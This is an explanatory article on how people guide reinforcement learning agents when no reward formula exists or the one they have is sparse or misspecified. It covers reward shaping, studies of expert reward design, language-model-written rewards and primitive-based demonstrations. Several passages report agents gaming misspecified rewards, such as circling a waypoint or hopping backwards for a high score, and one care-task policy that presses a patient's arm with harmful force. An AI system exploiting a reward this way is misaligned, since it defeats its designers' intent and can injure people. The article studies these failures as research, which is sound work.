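# Human steering of reinforcement learning agents before the reward is fully specified

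## What does it mean to steer an agent before its reward is settled?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a formula called the reward function scores each step of its behaviour, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to raise its total score over time. This requires a formula, and for many ordinary jobs nobody has one. Someone who wants a robot to tidy a table can clear the table while the robot's cameras record her, push the robot's arm towards the right cup, and recognise a tidy table when she sees one, but she cannot write "tidy" as a formula over camera pixels and joint angles. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used nearly the same example, a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg, and warned that a simple formula that roughly captures the job will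 often produce behaviour that scores well without satisfying the person who wrote the formula.

Steering is any human input that shapes what an agent does other than by writing its reward function. Examples include moving a robot's arm by hand and recording a demonstration. Steering seldom removes reward altogether. More often, the human input becomes part of the data from which a program learns a reward, or it supplements a very simple reward, such as one point for a clear table. It is therefore useful to ask of any steering method which reward, if any, the agent still maximises.

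### The learning loop

At each time step the agent receives a description of its situation, the state s, and chooses an action a. The rule by which it chooses is its policy, written π(s, a), the probability of taking action a in state s. The environment then moves to a new state, the reward function R returns a number r, and the loop begins again. Najar and Chetouani (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, a survey of ways to teach such agents, write this in the standard form of a Markov decision process, the tuple (S, A, T, R, γ). S and A are the possible states and actions, and T gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent's task is to maximise the expected return, where the return G is the discounted sum of rewards over a run:

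G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Suppose two cups stand on a table beside an empty shelf. Grasping a cup takes one step and putting it on the shelf takes another. The reward is 1 whenever a cup lands on the shelf and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.9. A robot that starts at t = 0 and shelves both cups without delay collects its rewards at t = 1 and t = 3, so G = 0.9 + 0.729 = 1.629. A robot that stops after one cup gets 0.9, so learning favours the policy that shelves both. A rollout is one run of a policy from a given starting state, real or simulated.

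Many algorithms also estimate the action value Q(s, a), which is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. For the robot that shelves both cups, the value of grasping the first one is also 1.629. The agent usually knows neither R nor T at first, so it has to try actions to learn which ones lead to high returns. This is called exploration. A common method is to take the action with the highest Q most of the time and a random action occasionally.

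### Three kinds of unfinished reward

Sometimes there is no reward function. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot that has finished its general training and now has to learn where its new owners like things put away. No formula for this exists when the robot arrives, and the paper acknowledges that there might be no true reward function to discover if the only standard is subjective and perhaps inconsistent taste. For example, two owners can disagree about whether the reading glasses belong on the table.

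In other tasks the designer can write only a test for success. The table robot might get 1 when the table is bare and 0 at every other step. Such a sparse reward can be accurate and still teach the robot very little, because random joint movements almost never clear a table and every failed run scores zero, however close it came. The usual remedy is reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards for progress. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, used a shaped reward for a simulated arm that had to push a medicine box across a table. The reward combined the distances between the gripper, the box and the target with a bonus of 1,000 for getting the box to the target.

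A detailed reward, such as the one for shelving cups, can also be wrong. A robot can shelve one cup, take it down and put it back repeatedly, earning 1 every second step for as long as it runs. Its return approaches 0.9/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.74, against 1.629 for tidying the table. This is reward misspecification, in which the best-scoring behaviour is not what the designer wanted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) attributes part of the problem to shaping, because intermediate rewards often go to behaviour that usually accompanies success but has no value of its own.

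Potential-based shaping, described in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), guards against loops of this kind. The designer gives every state a score φ, and the agent receives an extra reward of γφ(s′) − φ(s) for moving from state s to state s′. If φ is the number of cups on the shelf and this reward replaces the point per cup, putting up the first cup at t = 1 earns 0.9, discounted to 0.81. Taking it down at t = 2 loses 1, also discounted to 0.81, so the loop earns nothing. The extra rewards are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, so they can't correct a policy that is wrong because the underlying reward is wrong.

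When an agent has no reward, a person's input has to convey the goal itself. When the reward is sparse, it already defines the goal, and the person only has to guide the agent to states where it can earn reward. A misspecified reward is more difficult, because the person's input conflicts with the reward the agent is still maximising.

### Where a person can act

Najar and Chetouani first classify teaching signals by who performs the task. In a demonstration, the teacher performs it, while advice is any teaching signal she can give without doing so. General advice, such as "never stack the glasses", applies to the whole task, and the teacher can give it before training starts. Contextual advice depends on the state in which she gives it. It is guidance if it concerns the next action and feedback if it concerns the last one.

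*Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) divides human involvement over a system's life into development, learning, evaluation and deployment. Specialists define the states, actions and reward function during development, and most teaching takes place during learning. At evaluation, people who know the application decide whether the agent is ready, needs more training or needs a different problem definition, which can mean changing a reward that had seemed settled.

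Five channels cover most of what a person can do:

| Channel | With the table robot | What it changes in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Available actions | Supply "grasp the nearest cup" as one action, or forbid touching the candle | Exploration |
| Examples | Clear the table while the robot records | Training data or a learned reward |
| Corrections during a run | Take over the arm as it swings towards a vase | The executed action, then usually the training data |
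| Judgements afterwards | Watch two clips and pick the tidier result | Usually a learned reward |
| Commands at run time | Point at the cup to move next | The executed action |

**Available actions.** A behavioural primitive is a ready-made behaviour that a person or an agent can call as a single action. In *An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design*, Rahtz, Fang and colleagues (2019) built primitives such as "fly stably left" for a game about landing a spacecraft. Each of their primitives is a policy that runs for a fixed number of time steps before the next choice. The formal version, called an option, also specifies where the behaviour may start and when it stops. Primitives affect exploration by changing what an agent can reach through random choices. Suppose shelving a cup takes twenty joint movements, each chosen from four possibilities, and only one sequence works. An agent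 acting at random would succeed about once in a trillion attempts. If its only actions were "grasp" and "shelve", it would need just two correct choices and would succeed once in four attempts.

A person can also take actions away, a technique known as action pruning. Abel and colleagues illustrate it on a grid where the goal pays +1 and a lava pit pays −200. A human, or a program standing in for one, checks each move the agent proposes. If the move leads into lava, the program blocks it, leaves the agent on its square and returns a reward of −200 or lower. The agent's data doesn't show that anyone intervened, so the agent can't distinguish the lava from a wall that carries a large penalty for bumping into it. Blocking an action can therefore change the rewards an agent receives as well as the actions it can try.

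A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task, sometimes using primitives. It is written as a sequence of states and actions, (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁) and so on. Its effect depends on how the designer uses it. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to output the demonstrated action in each state, without using a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrated behaviour, then trains the agent on that reward. A designer can also use the demonstration only to guide the agent towards promising parts of the task, and rely on an existing reward to evaluate its behaviour.

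In the interface that Rahtz and colleagues built, a person demonstrates a task by choosing among primitives rather than by moving a robot's arm. She sees a short simulated rollout for each primitive and picks the one she likes best. The next set of rollouts starts where the chosen one ended. The record contains a path through the task and, at every step, a judgement that one rollout was better than the others.

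A **correction**, or intervention, is a human takeover or adjustment while the agent is acting. It takes effect immediately, as when a person redirects a robot's arm, and it may have a lasting effect if the system stores the corrected action and trains on it. The literature uses the word more loosely. Najar and Chetouani use "corrective feedback" to mean a message that gives the right action after the agent has acted, so the learning algorithm has to attach the message to the previous state. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, define a correction as a change Δξ to a stretch of behaviour ξ that makes it better, ξ + Δξ ≻ ξ. Under that definition, a correction can also train a reward if the person's version is in fact an improvement.

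The simplest judgement a person can give an agent is evaluative feedback, a score such as +1 or −1 for something it has just done. In a preference comparison, the person judges which of two pieces of behaviour is better. This is easier than giving a demonstration, because she only has to recognise good behaviour. Comparisons therefore help with a robot that has many joints, arranged so differently from a human's that nobody could demonstrate what it should do.

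Christiano and colleagues turn comparisons into a reward as follows. A person watches two clips, each one or two seconds long, and says which she prefers. A neural network, the reward model, assigns a predicted reward to every step. If the predicted rewards add up to R₁ over the first clip and R₂ over the second, the model gives the first clip this probability of being the preferred one:

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

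If the model gives 2 to a clip in which two cups reach the shelf and 1 to a clip in which one does, it predicts that the person will choose the first about 73 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the model so that its predictions best fit the recorded choices, while an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the predicted reward, without the person having written a reward formula.

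Najar and Chetouani list four points at which advice can enter: the reward function, the value function, the policy and the decision. Suppose the owner says "good" as the agent puts a cup on the shelf. If the designer adds her praise to the reward as a score, the return carries some of the credit back to earlier steps, such as grasping the cup. Adding the score to the action value Q credits only the action she praised, and a policy update makes that action more likely in that state. The decision point suits suggestions better than praise. An instruction to take the blue cup can override the agent's next choice without changing its policy or values, so the agent learns only from what happens afterwards.

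Recent robotics papers use "steering" in a narrower sense, for changing what a trained policy does at run time without changing the policy itself. *Steertuning Policies from a Few Human Videos* (2026) contrasts this with fine-tuning, which alters the network's weights, and notes that steering alone cannot teach behaviour the base policy lacks. With *RoboPrompt* (2026), a user draws a trace, marks a target point or gives a rough direction, and the system turns this into a draft movement that the base policy refines. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) works on vision-language-action models, large robot policies that turn camera images and a written command into movements. The policies it studies produce a movement as a sequence of discrete symbols. The system inserts symbols derived from the user's input into that sequence, and the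 policy completes the rest.

A command of this kind doesn't change how the robot behaves later unless someone saves the steered runs and trains on them, as in *RoboPrompt*. The command then becomes training data, much like a correction.

People who have never trained a robot go beyond these channels. Hilpert and colleagues showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots learning and asked how they would help. The answers included praise, corrections and demonstrations. Some people also wanted to give the robot facts, such as a map of the dirt and furniture, and some would have deliberately left it alone. A map changes the agent's information about its state, which Abel and colleagues treat separately from changes to actions and rewards. Leaving the robot alone changes nothing in the loop, and most learning algorithms cannot detect whether the teacher is satisfied or has left the room.

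## Why not simply write the reward function first?

For many tasks, a line or two of code can test for success. Textbooks usually advise rewarding that outcome and letting the agent discover how to reach it. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) observes that practitioners seldom follow this advice, because agents learn poorly from a reward they almost never receive. So designers add intermediate rewards, which are easy to get wrong.

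Suppose a delivery robot has to reach a goal that lies beyond a waypoint. Reaching the goal pays 10 and ends the run. To help the robot find its way, the designer also pays 1 for every visit to the waypoint, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The robot can step off the waypoint and back on in two moves, so from its first visit onwards it can collect

1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.9801) ≈ 50

An agent that goes on to the goal earns 1 for the visit and a little under 10 for the arrival. The policy with the highest return therefore never reaches the goal. Agents do learn such policies. In the 1990s, an agent learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop.

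Raising the goal reward works only if the designer raises it enough. If the goal is one move past the waypoint, the reward has to be about 50 before finishing beats circling. If the goal is fifty moves past, the reward has to be more than 81. These thresholds also depend on γ. At γ = 0.9, circling is worth only about 5.3, and the original 10 is enough for any goal up to eight moves away. Whether a reward function is right can therefore depend on a setting of the learning algorithm. Rewarding only the first visit to the waypoint would also break the loop, but then the robot's state has to record whether it has already been there.

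### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Potential-based shaping removes the loop without this tuning. Its extra reward for a move from s to s′ depends only on the designer's scores for the two states, known as their potentials and written Φ:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If F replaces the bonus for visits, and the potential is 1 at the waypoint and 0 elsewhere, an agent that steps onto the waypoint and off again gains no net reward from F.

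The same cancellation happens over a whole run. The discounted shaping rewards add up to

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

Every potential after the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, leaving only −Φ(s₀). This term depends on the starting state, which the agent does not control, so shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, prove that this preserves the entire ranking of behaviours, not only which is best, as long as they share the same distribution of starting states.

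*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) established the original result and traced some well-known shaping bugs to rewards that do not have this form. It also proved a kind of converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other change except rescaling the whole reward may alter which policy is best.

If runs can end, every final state must have a potential of zero, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states. Otherwise the last term of the sum does not cancel. Suppose a ledge beside the goal has a potential of 8 because it is so close. A robot that ends its run by falling off the ledge keeps a discounted 8 as reward, although it did nothing useful. The paper also notes that learning speed depends on the choice of potential. The guarantee concerns which policy is best,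 so an agent with an unhelpful potential may still take very long to find that policy.

A designer does not have to invent the potential. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), a model that handles both images and text supplies it, and the system keeps improving it during training. A mistaken potential does not change the ranking of policies, so in theory the model's errors only lengthen training. This relies on an extension of the proof to potentials that change over time. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, treats such guarantees as conditional in modern training systems, many of which learn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. For example, if the buffer holds rewards computed from an old potential, they may not cancel against rewards from the new one.

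### How experts write rewards

Few practitioners shape rewards this carefully. When Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 of them, 92 per cent said they had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. They wrote a reward, trained an agent, looked at the result and adjusted the numbers.

Booth and colleagues studied the effects of this habit in a small gridworld called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can move, eat or drink. It can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty, and at every step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. Its task is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger. The true measure is easy to write as a sparse reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. Someone who wants a denser reward must choose four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

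In their first experiments, which involved no participants, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the action values Q. They ranked the functions by how well the agents did on the true measure, then changed the discount factor and ranked them again. The agreement between the rankings at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One function gave average scores between 87,000 and 102,000 at γ = 0.8, and between 5,000 and 20,000 at γ = 0.99. In a test with 107 functions, changing the learning algorithm also mostly scrambled the order. The plain sparse reward was the best of the 107 for two of the four algorithms.

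The second part was a study of 30 people from four US research universities, most of them doctoral students. Each had an hour to train the best agent they could by choosing the reward function, the algorithm and its settings, and the top ten earned a bonus. Of the participants, 97 per cent shaped the reward, even though every algorithm on offer could learn from the sparse one.

Of the submitted functions, 53 per cent failed to encode the task. Booth and colleagues checked this by computing the best policy for each function with a planning method instead of training an agent, so slow learning cannot explain the failures. 83 per cent of the functions led to the right behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47 per cent did when they were in opposite corners. Booth and colleagues see this as support for inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence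 of what the designer wanted, not as the final definition.

The most common cause was that participants (83 per cent) ranked the four conditions by how good each one seemed and chose numbers to match. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for being both. Under these numbers, the best policy is to stay at the water and keep drinking, which collects 0.3 at almost every step, even though the order of the rewards looks sensible. The waypoint caused the same problem for the delivery robot. Only 30 per cent of participants remarked on how rewards add up over time. One of them warned that a positive reward for "hungry but not thirsty" would keep the agent at the water, but still submitted a function that gave 0.5 for it.

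Booth and colleagues also found overfitting, in which a reward function suits the particular algorithm its designer used. Among the 22 participants who had tried several functions and whose final choice worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68 per cent) had dropped a function that did clearly better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test is fairly lenient, since one algorithm out of three is enough and the required margin was 20,000 hunger-free steps over a million steps of training. Some of the gaps were much larger. One participant abandoned a function that scored 138,092 with one of the algorithms and submitted one that scored 1,031.

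This was an hour's work on one toy task, and seven of the experts were advanced undergraduates. An engineer with a month to work would probably notice if the agent never left the water, but she would also have to choose far more than four numbers.

### Rewards for driving

Published research has errors of the same kind. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive cars, nearly all in respected venues. Thirteen clearly shaped their rewards. Some rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane, and one penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned the reward by trial and error.

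For the nine papers that gave enough detail, Knox and colleagues compared the return of a car that stays parked with the return of a car that drives halfway to its destination and then crashes. The crash scored higher under seven of the nine reward functions.

Passing this test is not enough, because a real trip carries only some risk of a crash. Suppose a reward function gives 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash, the figures in an example from Muslimani and colleagues. If p is the chance of success, driving and parking are equally good when

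10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 5/6. An agent with this reward should set off even if one trip in seven ends in a crash. To make it stay parked whenever the risk exceeds one crash in 10,000 trips, the designer would have to raise the penalty to about 100,000.

Knox and colleagues made this calculation for all nine functions and converted the results into kilometres per crash. Even under the strictest function, a policy would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as the team's rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. Crashes matter less in only one of the nine papers, which was about a racing video game.

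One reason to set the penalty low is that an agent that crashes all the time at first may learn from a huge penalty never to move. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues propose either starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves, or starting from a policy that already drives tolerably well. The second proposal is a form of steering if the starting policy comes from people, for example from recordings of their driving. It also fits the textbook advice to put knowledge about how to behave in the agent's initial policy or value estimates, not in its reward.

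### Are people worse at rewards than at anything else?

These failures would be a weaker argument against rewards if people made just as many mistakes with the alternatives. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested one alternative, a goal, defined as a list of facts that should be true at the end of the task. Fifteen participants without AI expertise watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, an arm stacking blocks and a self-driving car fetching a passenger. For each video, they had to write a specification that would produce the same behaviour, once as a goal and once as a reward, in the form of a table of scores for actions in different situations.

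Participants got 47 per cent of the rewards and 18 per cent of the goals right. Many had listed facts that were true during the video, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", although the robot puts it down before the video ends. Rani and colleagues then changed the videos to show when facts became false, and five new participants got 67 per cent of the rewards and 73 per cent of the goals right. In a third version, people scored facts without having to think about actions, and got 67 per cent of both right.

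Still, people disliked writing rewards. In the main study, they spent about 80 per cent longer on rewards than on goals and reported that rewards took more effort, and 87 per cent found goals easier.

The result is evidence against the idea that ordinary people cannot express what they want in numbers, but the study's conditions suited rewards. The agents could not get stuck in loops, which was the problem with the experts' rewards in Hungry Thirsty. Rani and colleagues also computed the behaviour that each reward implied instead of training an agent on it, so participants could write a sparse reward without making learning harder. Goals are also written specifications, and the study did not test whether the same people would have done better by demonstrating the task or correcting a robot.

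### Letting a language model write the reward

A language model can take over the trial and error. Eureka, published in 2024, gives a language model the task description and the simulator's source code and has it write a batch of reward programs. The system trains a policy under each program and keeps the program whose policy does best at the task. It then gives the model a summary of how each component of that reward changed during training, and the model writes the next batch. In one run on a button-pressing task, the eight first-round rewards led to success rates ranging from zero to 89 per cent.

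Eureka's successors change parts of this loop. CARD saves training time by rejecting reward programs that fail to score recorded successes above recorded failures. REvolve keeps a population of rewards and combines them, and in its original form people chose between videos of the resulting policies. RDA has a vision-language model rate frames from each rollout instead of using a task score.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026), by researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program, at the University of Edinburgh and at Anthropic, reports that automatically designed rewards typically far surpass handwritten ones. The paper introduced a benchmark called BIRD. Methods for automated reward design had been hard to compare because each came with its own code, language model and training procedure. BIRD expresses 14 of them as settings of one program. The researchers compared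 six on up to 21 simulated robotics tasks, using the same language model to write every reward. Most searches trained 40 policies, eight in each of five rounds. REvolve did best overall, and the other five were surprisingly close to one another.

The researchers also switched 30 individual design choices on and off across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- evaluating the version of each policy that scored highest under its own reward during training
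- giving the language model its feedback as a summary
- judging candidate rewards by task success
- letting the language model see the last four turns of its history

Most of the cleverer ideas, including many of the researchers' own, made little difference. Adding five simple choices to RDA made it outperform every earlier method except REvolve. A variant that ranked candidates by the benchmark's own reward outperformed REvolve as well.

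The policies improved even though the search rarely moved the rewards closer to the ones that human designers had written for the benchmarks. In 40 combinations of method and task, the distance between the two fell significantly from the first round to the last in one case and rose in ten. That is fine for anyone who only needs a high score, but the value of that improvement depends on whether the score measures the right thing. Five of the six methods also used the benchmark's own score or success test as feedback, so a person had already done the hardest part of the specification.

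To see whether high scores went with good behaviour, two of the paper's authors rated 257 video clips on whether the robot completed the task and whether it did so naturally, without knowing which method had produced each clip. On two tasks with a simulated humanoid, walking and crawling, nine of 67 policies earned more than 75 per cent of the target reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. Odd training runs were not the cause, because simple scripts that the researchers wrote to make the humanoid hop while facing backwards or rock in place earned a comparable reward. In a simulated care task, a policy that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

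Of the 75 clips that the two raters rated as largely complete, 11 were clearly unnatural. These ratings do not establish how common such behaviour is, because there were only two raters and both knew the purpose of the study. The individual cases are still convincing, since it doesn't take a large panel to see that an agent hopping backwards is not walking.

The ratings also show that some behaviour is hard to judge by watching. The rank correlation between human completion ratings and the benchmark score was 0.78 on simple manipulation tasks but 0.36 on the care tasks, because a viewer can hardly see how hard a robot is pressing or whether its tool touches the right spot. The vision-language model that served as a judge was less accurate on the highest-scoring policies, so a search that relies on such a judge gets worse feedback once its policies become good. For those policies, the model's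 ratings missed the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost double its error elsewhere, while the human error stayed near 0.23.

### Checking a reward against human preferences

A designer can test a written reward before she trains anything on it. Muslimani and colleagues developed a score for this purpose, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which extends the comparison between the parked car and the crash to many pairs of outcomes. A person ranks a set of runs, and the reward function implies its own ranking through their returns. If there are no ties, the coefficient is

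(P − Q)/(P + Q)

where P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and Q is the number on which they disagree. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

The driving reward gives 10 for success, 0 for parking and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of a crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above parking, whereas most people would rank it below. The four options form six pairs, and the two rankings agree on the other five, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Potential-based shaping does not change the coefficient, provided that the runs in each pair share the same starting conditions.

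Muslimani and colleagues used Hungry Thirsty again in a study with 11 practitioners, who saw pairs of reward functions and picked the one in each pair that fitted an expert's ranking of 12 runs. With only the functions and the ranked runs, they picked the one that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time. This rose to 93 per cent when they also had the coefficient, and 95 per cent with an added plot of the rankings. The expert's ranking came from the task's true measure, so the study shows how useful the coefficient is when the ranking is correct. A real expert's ranking might contain mistakes and would take time to produce.

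Choosing between two finished functions is also easier than writing one. In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. The six who saw the coefficient wrote rewards whose agents landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts, compared with 20 per cent for the five who did not see it. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. The work remained tedious, and practitioners made an average of 44 revisions with the coefficient and 50 without it.

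In response, Muslimani and colleagues stopped asking people to set the weights. They turned the coefficient into a training objective and learned the reward directly from human comparisons of runs. On Lunar Lander and two simulated robotics tasks, these learned rewards did as well as or better than rewards trained with the usual method for preference comparisons. The expert for the Lunar Lander study had already compared 148 pairs of clips to provide a standard for checking the hand-written rewards, and the same comparisons could train a reward.

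These studies give steering some indirect support, but none of them compared people who wrote rewards with people who demonstrated or corrected behaviour. The participants in Hungry Thirsty could have avoided their errors by submitting the sparse reward, so their failures support leaving a correct reward alone at least as strongly as they support steering. People who judge behaviour can also make the experts' mistake. Booth and colleagues cite earlier work in which non-experts who trained an agent with their own feedback were similarly short-sighted about how reward accumulates. A person comparing videos of the itch-scratching robot could also easily miss the force on the patient's arm.

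The evidence for steering is clearest where the reward is correct but sparse. The designer can keep that reward, as some robotics teams do with simple success detectors, and use human input to guide the agent. For the delivery robot, a few demonstrated trips to the goal would replace the guidance from the waypoint bonus without rewarding the robot for circling.

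## How can a person build a complex behaviour out of simple ones?

A few demonstrated trips can guide a delivery robot only if somebody can drive it, and some machines are too hard to control. In Lunar Lander, the player steers a spacecraft by rotating it and firing its thrusters. She must tilt the craft to move sideways, but if she tilts it too far, it becomes unstable. Her demonstrations are then poor, and a policy that copies them will probably be poor too.

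In the method of Rahtz and colleagues, a person first builds easier controls by teaching the agent a few simple behaviours. She then demonstrates the harder task by switching between them, and can use whatever the agent learns from that as another building block. The agent maximises a reward at every stage, but she never writes a reward function.

### From labelled frames to a primitive

The user first browses videos of an agent acting at random and looks for states that could be useful later, such as moments when the craft is level and nearly still. She labels video frames as positive or negative examples of that state. The system looks up the game's measurements for each frame, including the craft's angle and velocity, and trains a neural network classifier on them. The classifier's output D(s) is the probability that state s is one the user had in mind. Rahtz and colleagues needed roughly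 400 labelled examples per state to make the classifier robust.

The classifier then takes the place of the reward function. The agent receives D(s) at every step, and Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trains a policy to collect as much of it as possible. Suppose that D is 1 when the craft is level and slow and 0 otherwise, and that γ is 0.99. A policy that steadies the craft after 20 steps and keeps it steady earns

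0.99²⁰/(1 − 0.99) ≈ 82

while a policy that reaches the state equally fast but then wobbles in and out of it on alternate steps earns about 41. The agent therefore learns to reach the state and stay there. For the delivery robot, staying around the waypoint was a failure because the robot had somewhere else to go. A primitive for steadying a spacecraft has no further destination, so the same incentive does no harm.

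This works for behaviours that a single frame can show. No single frame shows whether a quadcopter is flying a loop-the-loop, so the user would have to demonstrate the manoeuvre. She also can't label a state that the agent has never reached. Rahtz and colleagues describe, for example, a maze where a robot moving at random sees only the first few corridors. The user can label a spot at the end of those corridors and train a primitive to go there. Random movement there then takes the robot into new corridors, where she can label the next spot.

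### Choosing between short futures

Once the user has some primitives, they demonstrate a complex behaviour by repeatedly choosing the best of several simulated rollouts, one per primitive. The user needs these previews because a name such as "fly left" does not show exactly how the agent will move. Trained primitives are sometimes erratic, and a spacecraft's drift in low gravity is hard to predict.

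Rahtz and colleagues first tried behavioural cloning on these demonstrations, but the resulting policies often performed much worse than the demonstrations themselves. They then noticed that each pick also shows that the user preferred the chosen rollout to each of the rejected ones. With four primitives, each pick gives three comparisons, so eight demonstrations of 20 picks each would give 8 × 20 × 3 = 480 comparisons.

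The system fits a reward network r̂ to these comparisons with the formula of Christiano and colleagues, where σ¹ and σ² are now two rollouts from the same state:

P(σ¹ ≻ σ²) = exp Σr̂(σ¹) / (exp Σr̂(σ¹) + exp Σr̂(σ²))

This is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which is closely related to the Elo ratings used in chess. Training minimises a loss, the sum of −log P over all comparisons, where P is the predicted probability of the user's choice. Suppose the network currently predicts a total of 2 for the rollout she picked and 1, 1 and 0 for the others. Her pick implies three pairwise choices, with predicted probabilities of 0.73, 0.73 and 0.88, so the loss is 0.75. Raising the chosen rollout's total to 3 would cut the loss to 0.30, so training moves the predictions in that direction.

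People sometimes press the wrong button, even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allow for this by assuming that one answer in ten is random, which changes P to 0.9P + 0.05. If a person mistakenly picks a rollout that the network rates 5 points lower, the mistake then adds about 2.9 to the loss instead of 5.0, so it distorts the reward less.

The 480 comparisons contain less information than 480 separate judgements. A choice among four rollouts carries at most two bits, whereas three independent yes-or-no answers can carry three, and the user never says how the rejected rollouts compare. Her pick is also only the best of the rollouts she was shown. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) builds this limitation into a general model of human feedback.

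Comparisons between rollouts of equal length also do not determine the reward's zero point. Adding 1 to the reward for every step raises both totals by the same amount, so it changes none of the predicted choices. But it can change the agent's behaviour in a game that ends on landing, because the extra reward per step gives the agent a reason to stay in the air. Christiano and colleagues set the zero point by normalizing the predicted rewards to an average of zero.

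Reinforcement learning then trains a new policy on the fitted reward. If the policy can do the whole task, the user is finished. Otherwise she adds it to her primitives, or labels new goal states in the videos of her demonstrations, and repeats the process.

### Landing the spacecraft

Each episode of Lunar Lander begins with the craft falling at a random speed and angle. The user's first primitive, "stabilise descent", slowed and levelled the craft, but it was imperfect and sometimes let the craft drift gently to one side. The user labelled frames of this drifting as new goal states and used them to train "fly stably left" and "fly stably right". Slow, level sideways flight is the part that people find difficult with the original controls.

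A craft that always stabilises itself never lands, so the fourth primitive, "drop", switches the engines off close to the ground. Its examples were moments from the original random episodes when no engine was firing.

Defining the four primitives took about an hour. With them, 80 per cent of demonstrations ended in the landing zone. Rahtz and colleagues then trained the final policy from eight demonstrated episodes, which took about 15 minutes of human time and 90 minutes of training. The policy landed successfully in over 90 per cent of episodes.

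The policy thus did better than the demonstrations. One likely reason is that each pick means only that one rollout was better than the others from the same state. A demonstration that ends in a crash can still contain many good picks, but a policy that copied the whole demonstration would copy the crash too.

Rahtz and colleagues compared the result with two other methods, each with 15 minutes of human time. One was the original preference method, in which the person compares clips taken at random from the agent's own training. It produced a successful policy in one of three runs, and in the other two the agent learned to hover. The hovering agent's clips did not give the user an informative choice, so the agent could not learn to land from her answers. The other method was DAgger, an imitation technique that collects the correct actions for states the learner itself visits. The agent trained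 with DAgger learned to land, but often crash-landed or missed the target area.

### How far the result goes

The new method succeeded in all three of its runs, and the preference baseline succeeded in one of three. If the two methods were equally reliable and four of the six runs succeeded, those four would include all three of the new method's runs one time in five. The difference in success rates is therefore weak evidence that the new method is better, and it comes from a single simple game.

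The comparison also leaves out the hour spent on primitives, which brings the human time for the new method to about 75 minutes. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per comparison. At that pace, the baseline's 15 minutes would yield 180 to 300 comparisons, and 75 minutes would yield at least 900. Christiano and colleagues used 700 on simulated robotics tasks. The extra comparisons might have rescued some runs, although 900 clips of a hovering spacecraft are not much more informative than 200. The way the baseline failed is better evidence for the new method than the number of failures, because a person who can steer the agent towards the ground does not have to wait for it to get there by accident.

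The hour could also be worthwhile if the same primitives were reused for a second task, such as hovering above the left flag. Rahtz and colleagues did not try this or run a study with the non-technical users they designed the interface for.

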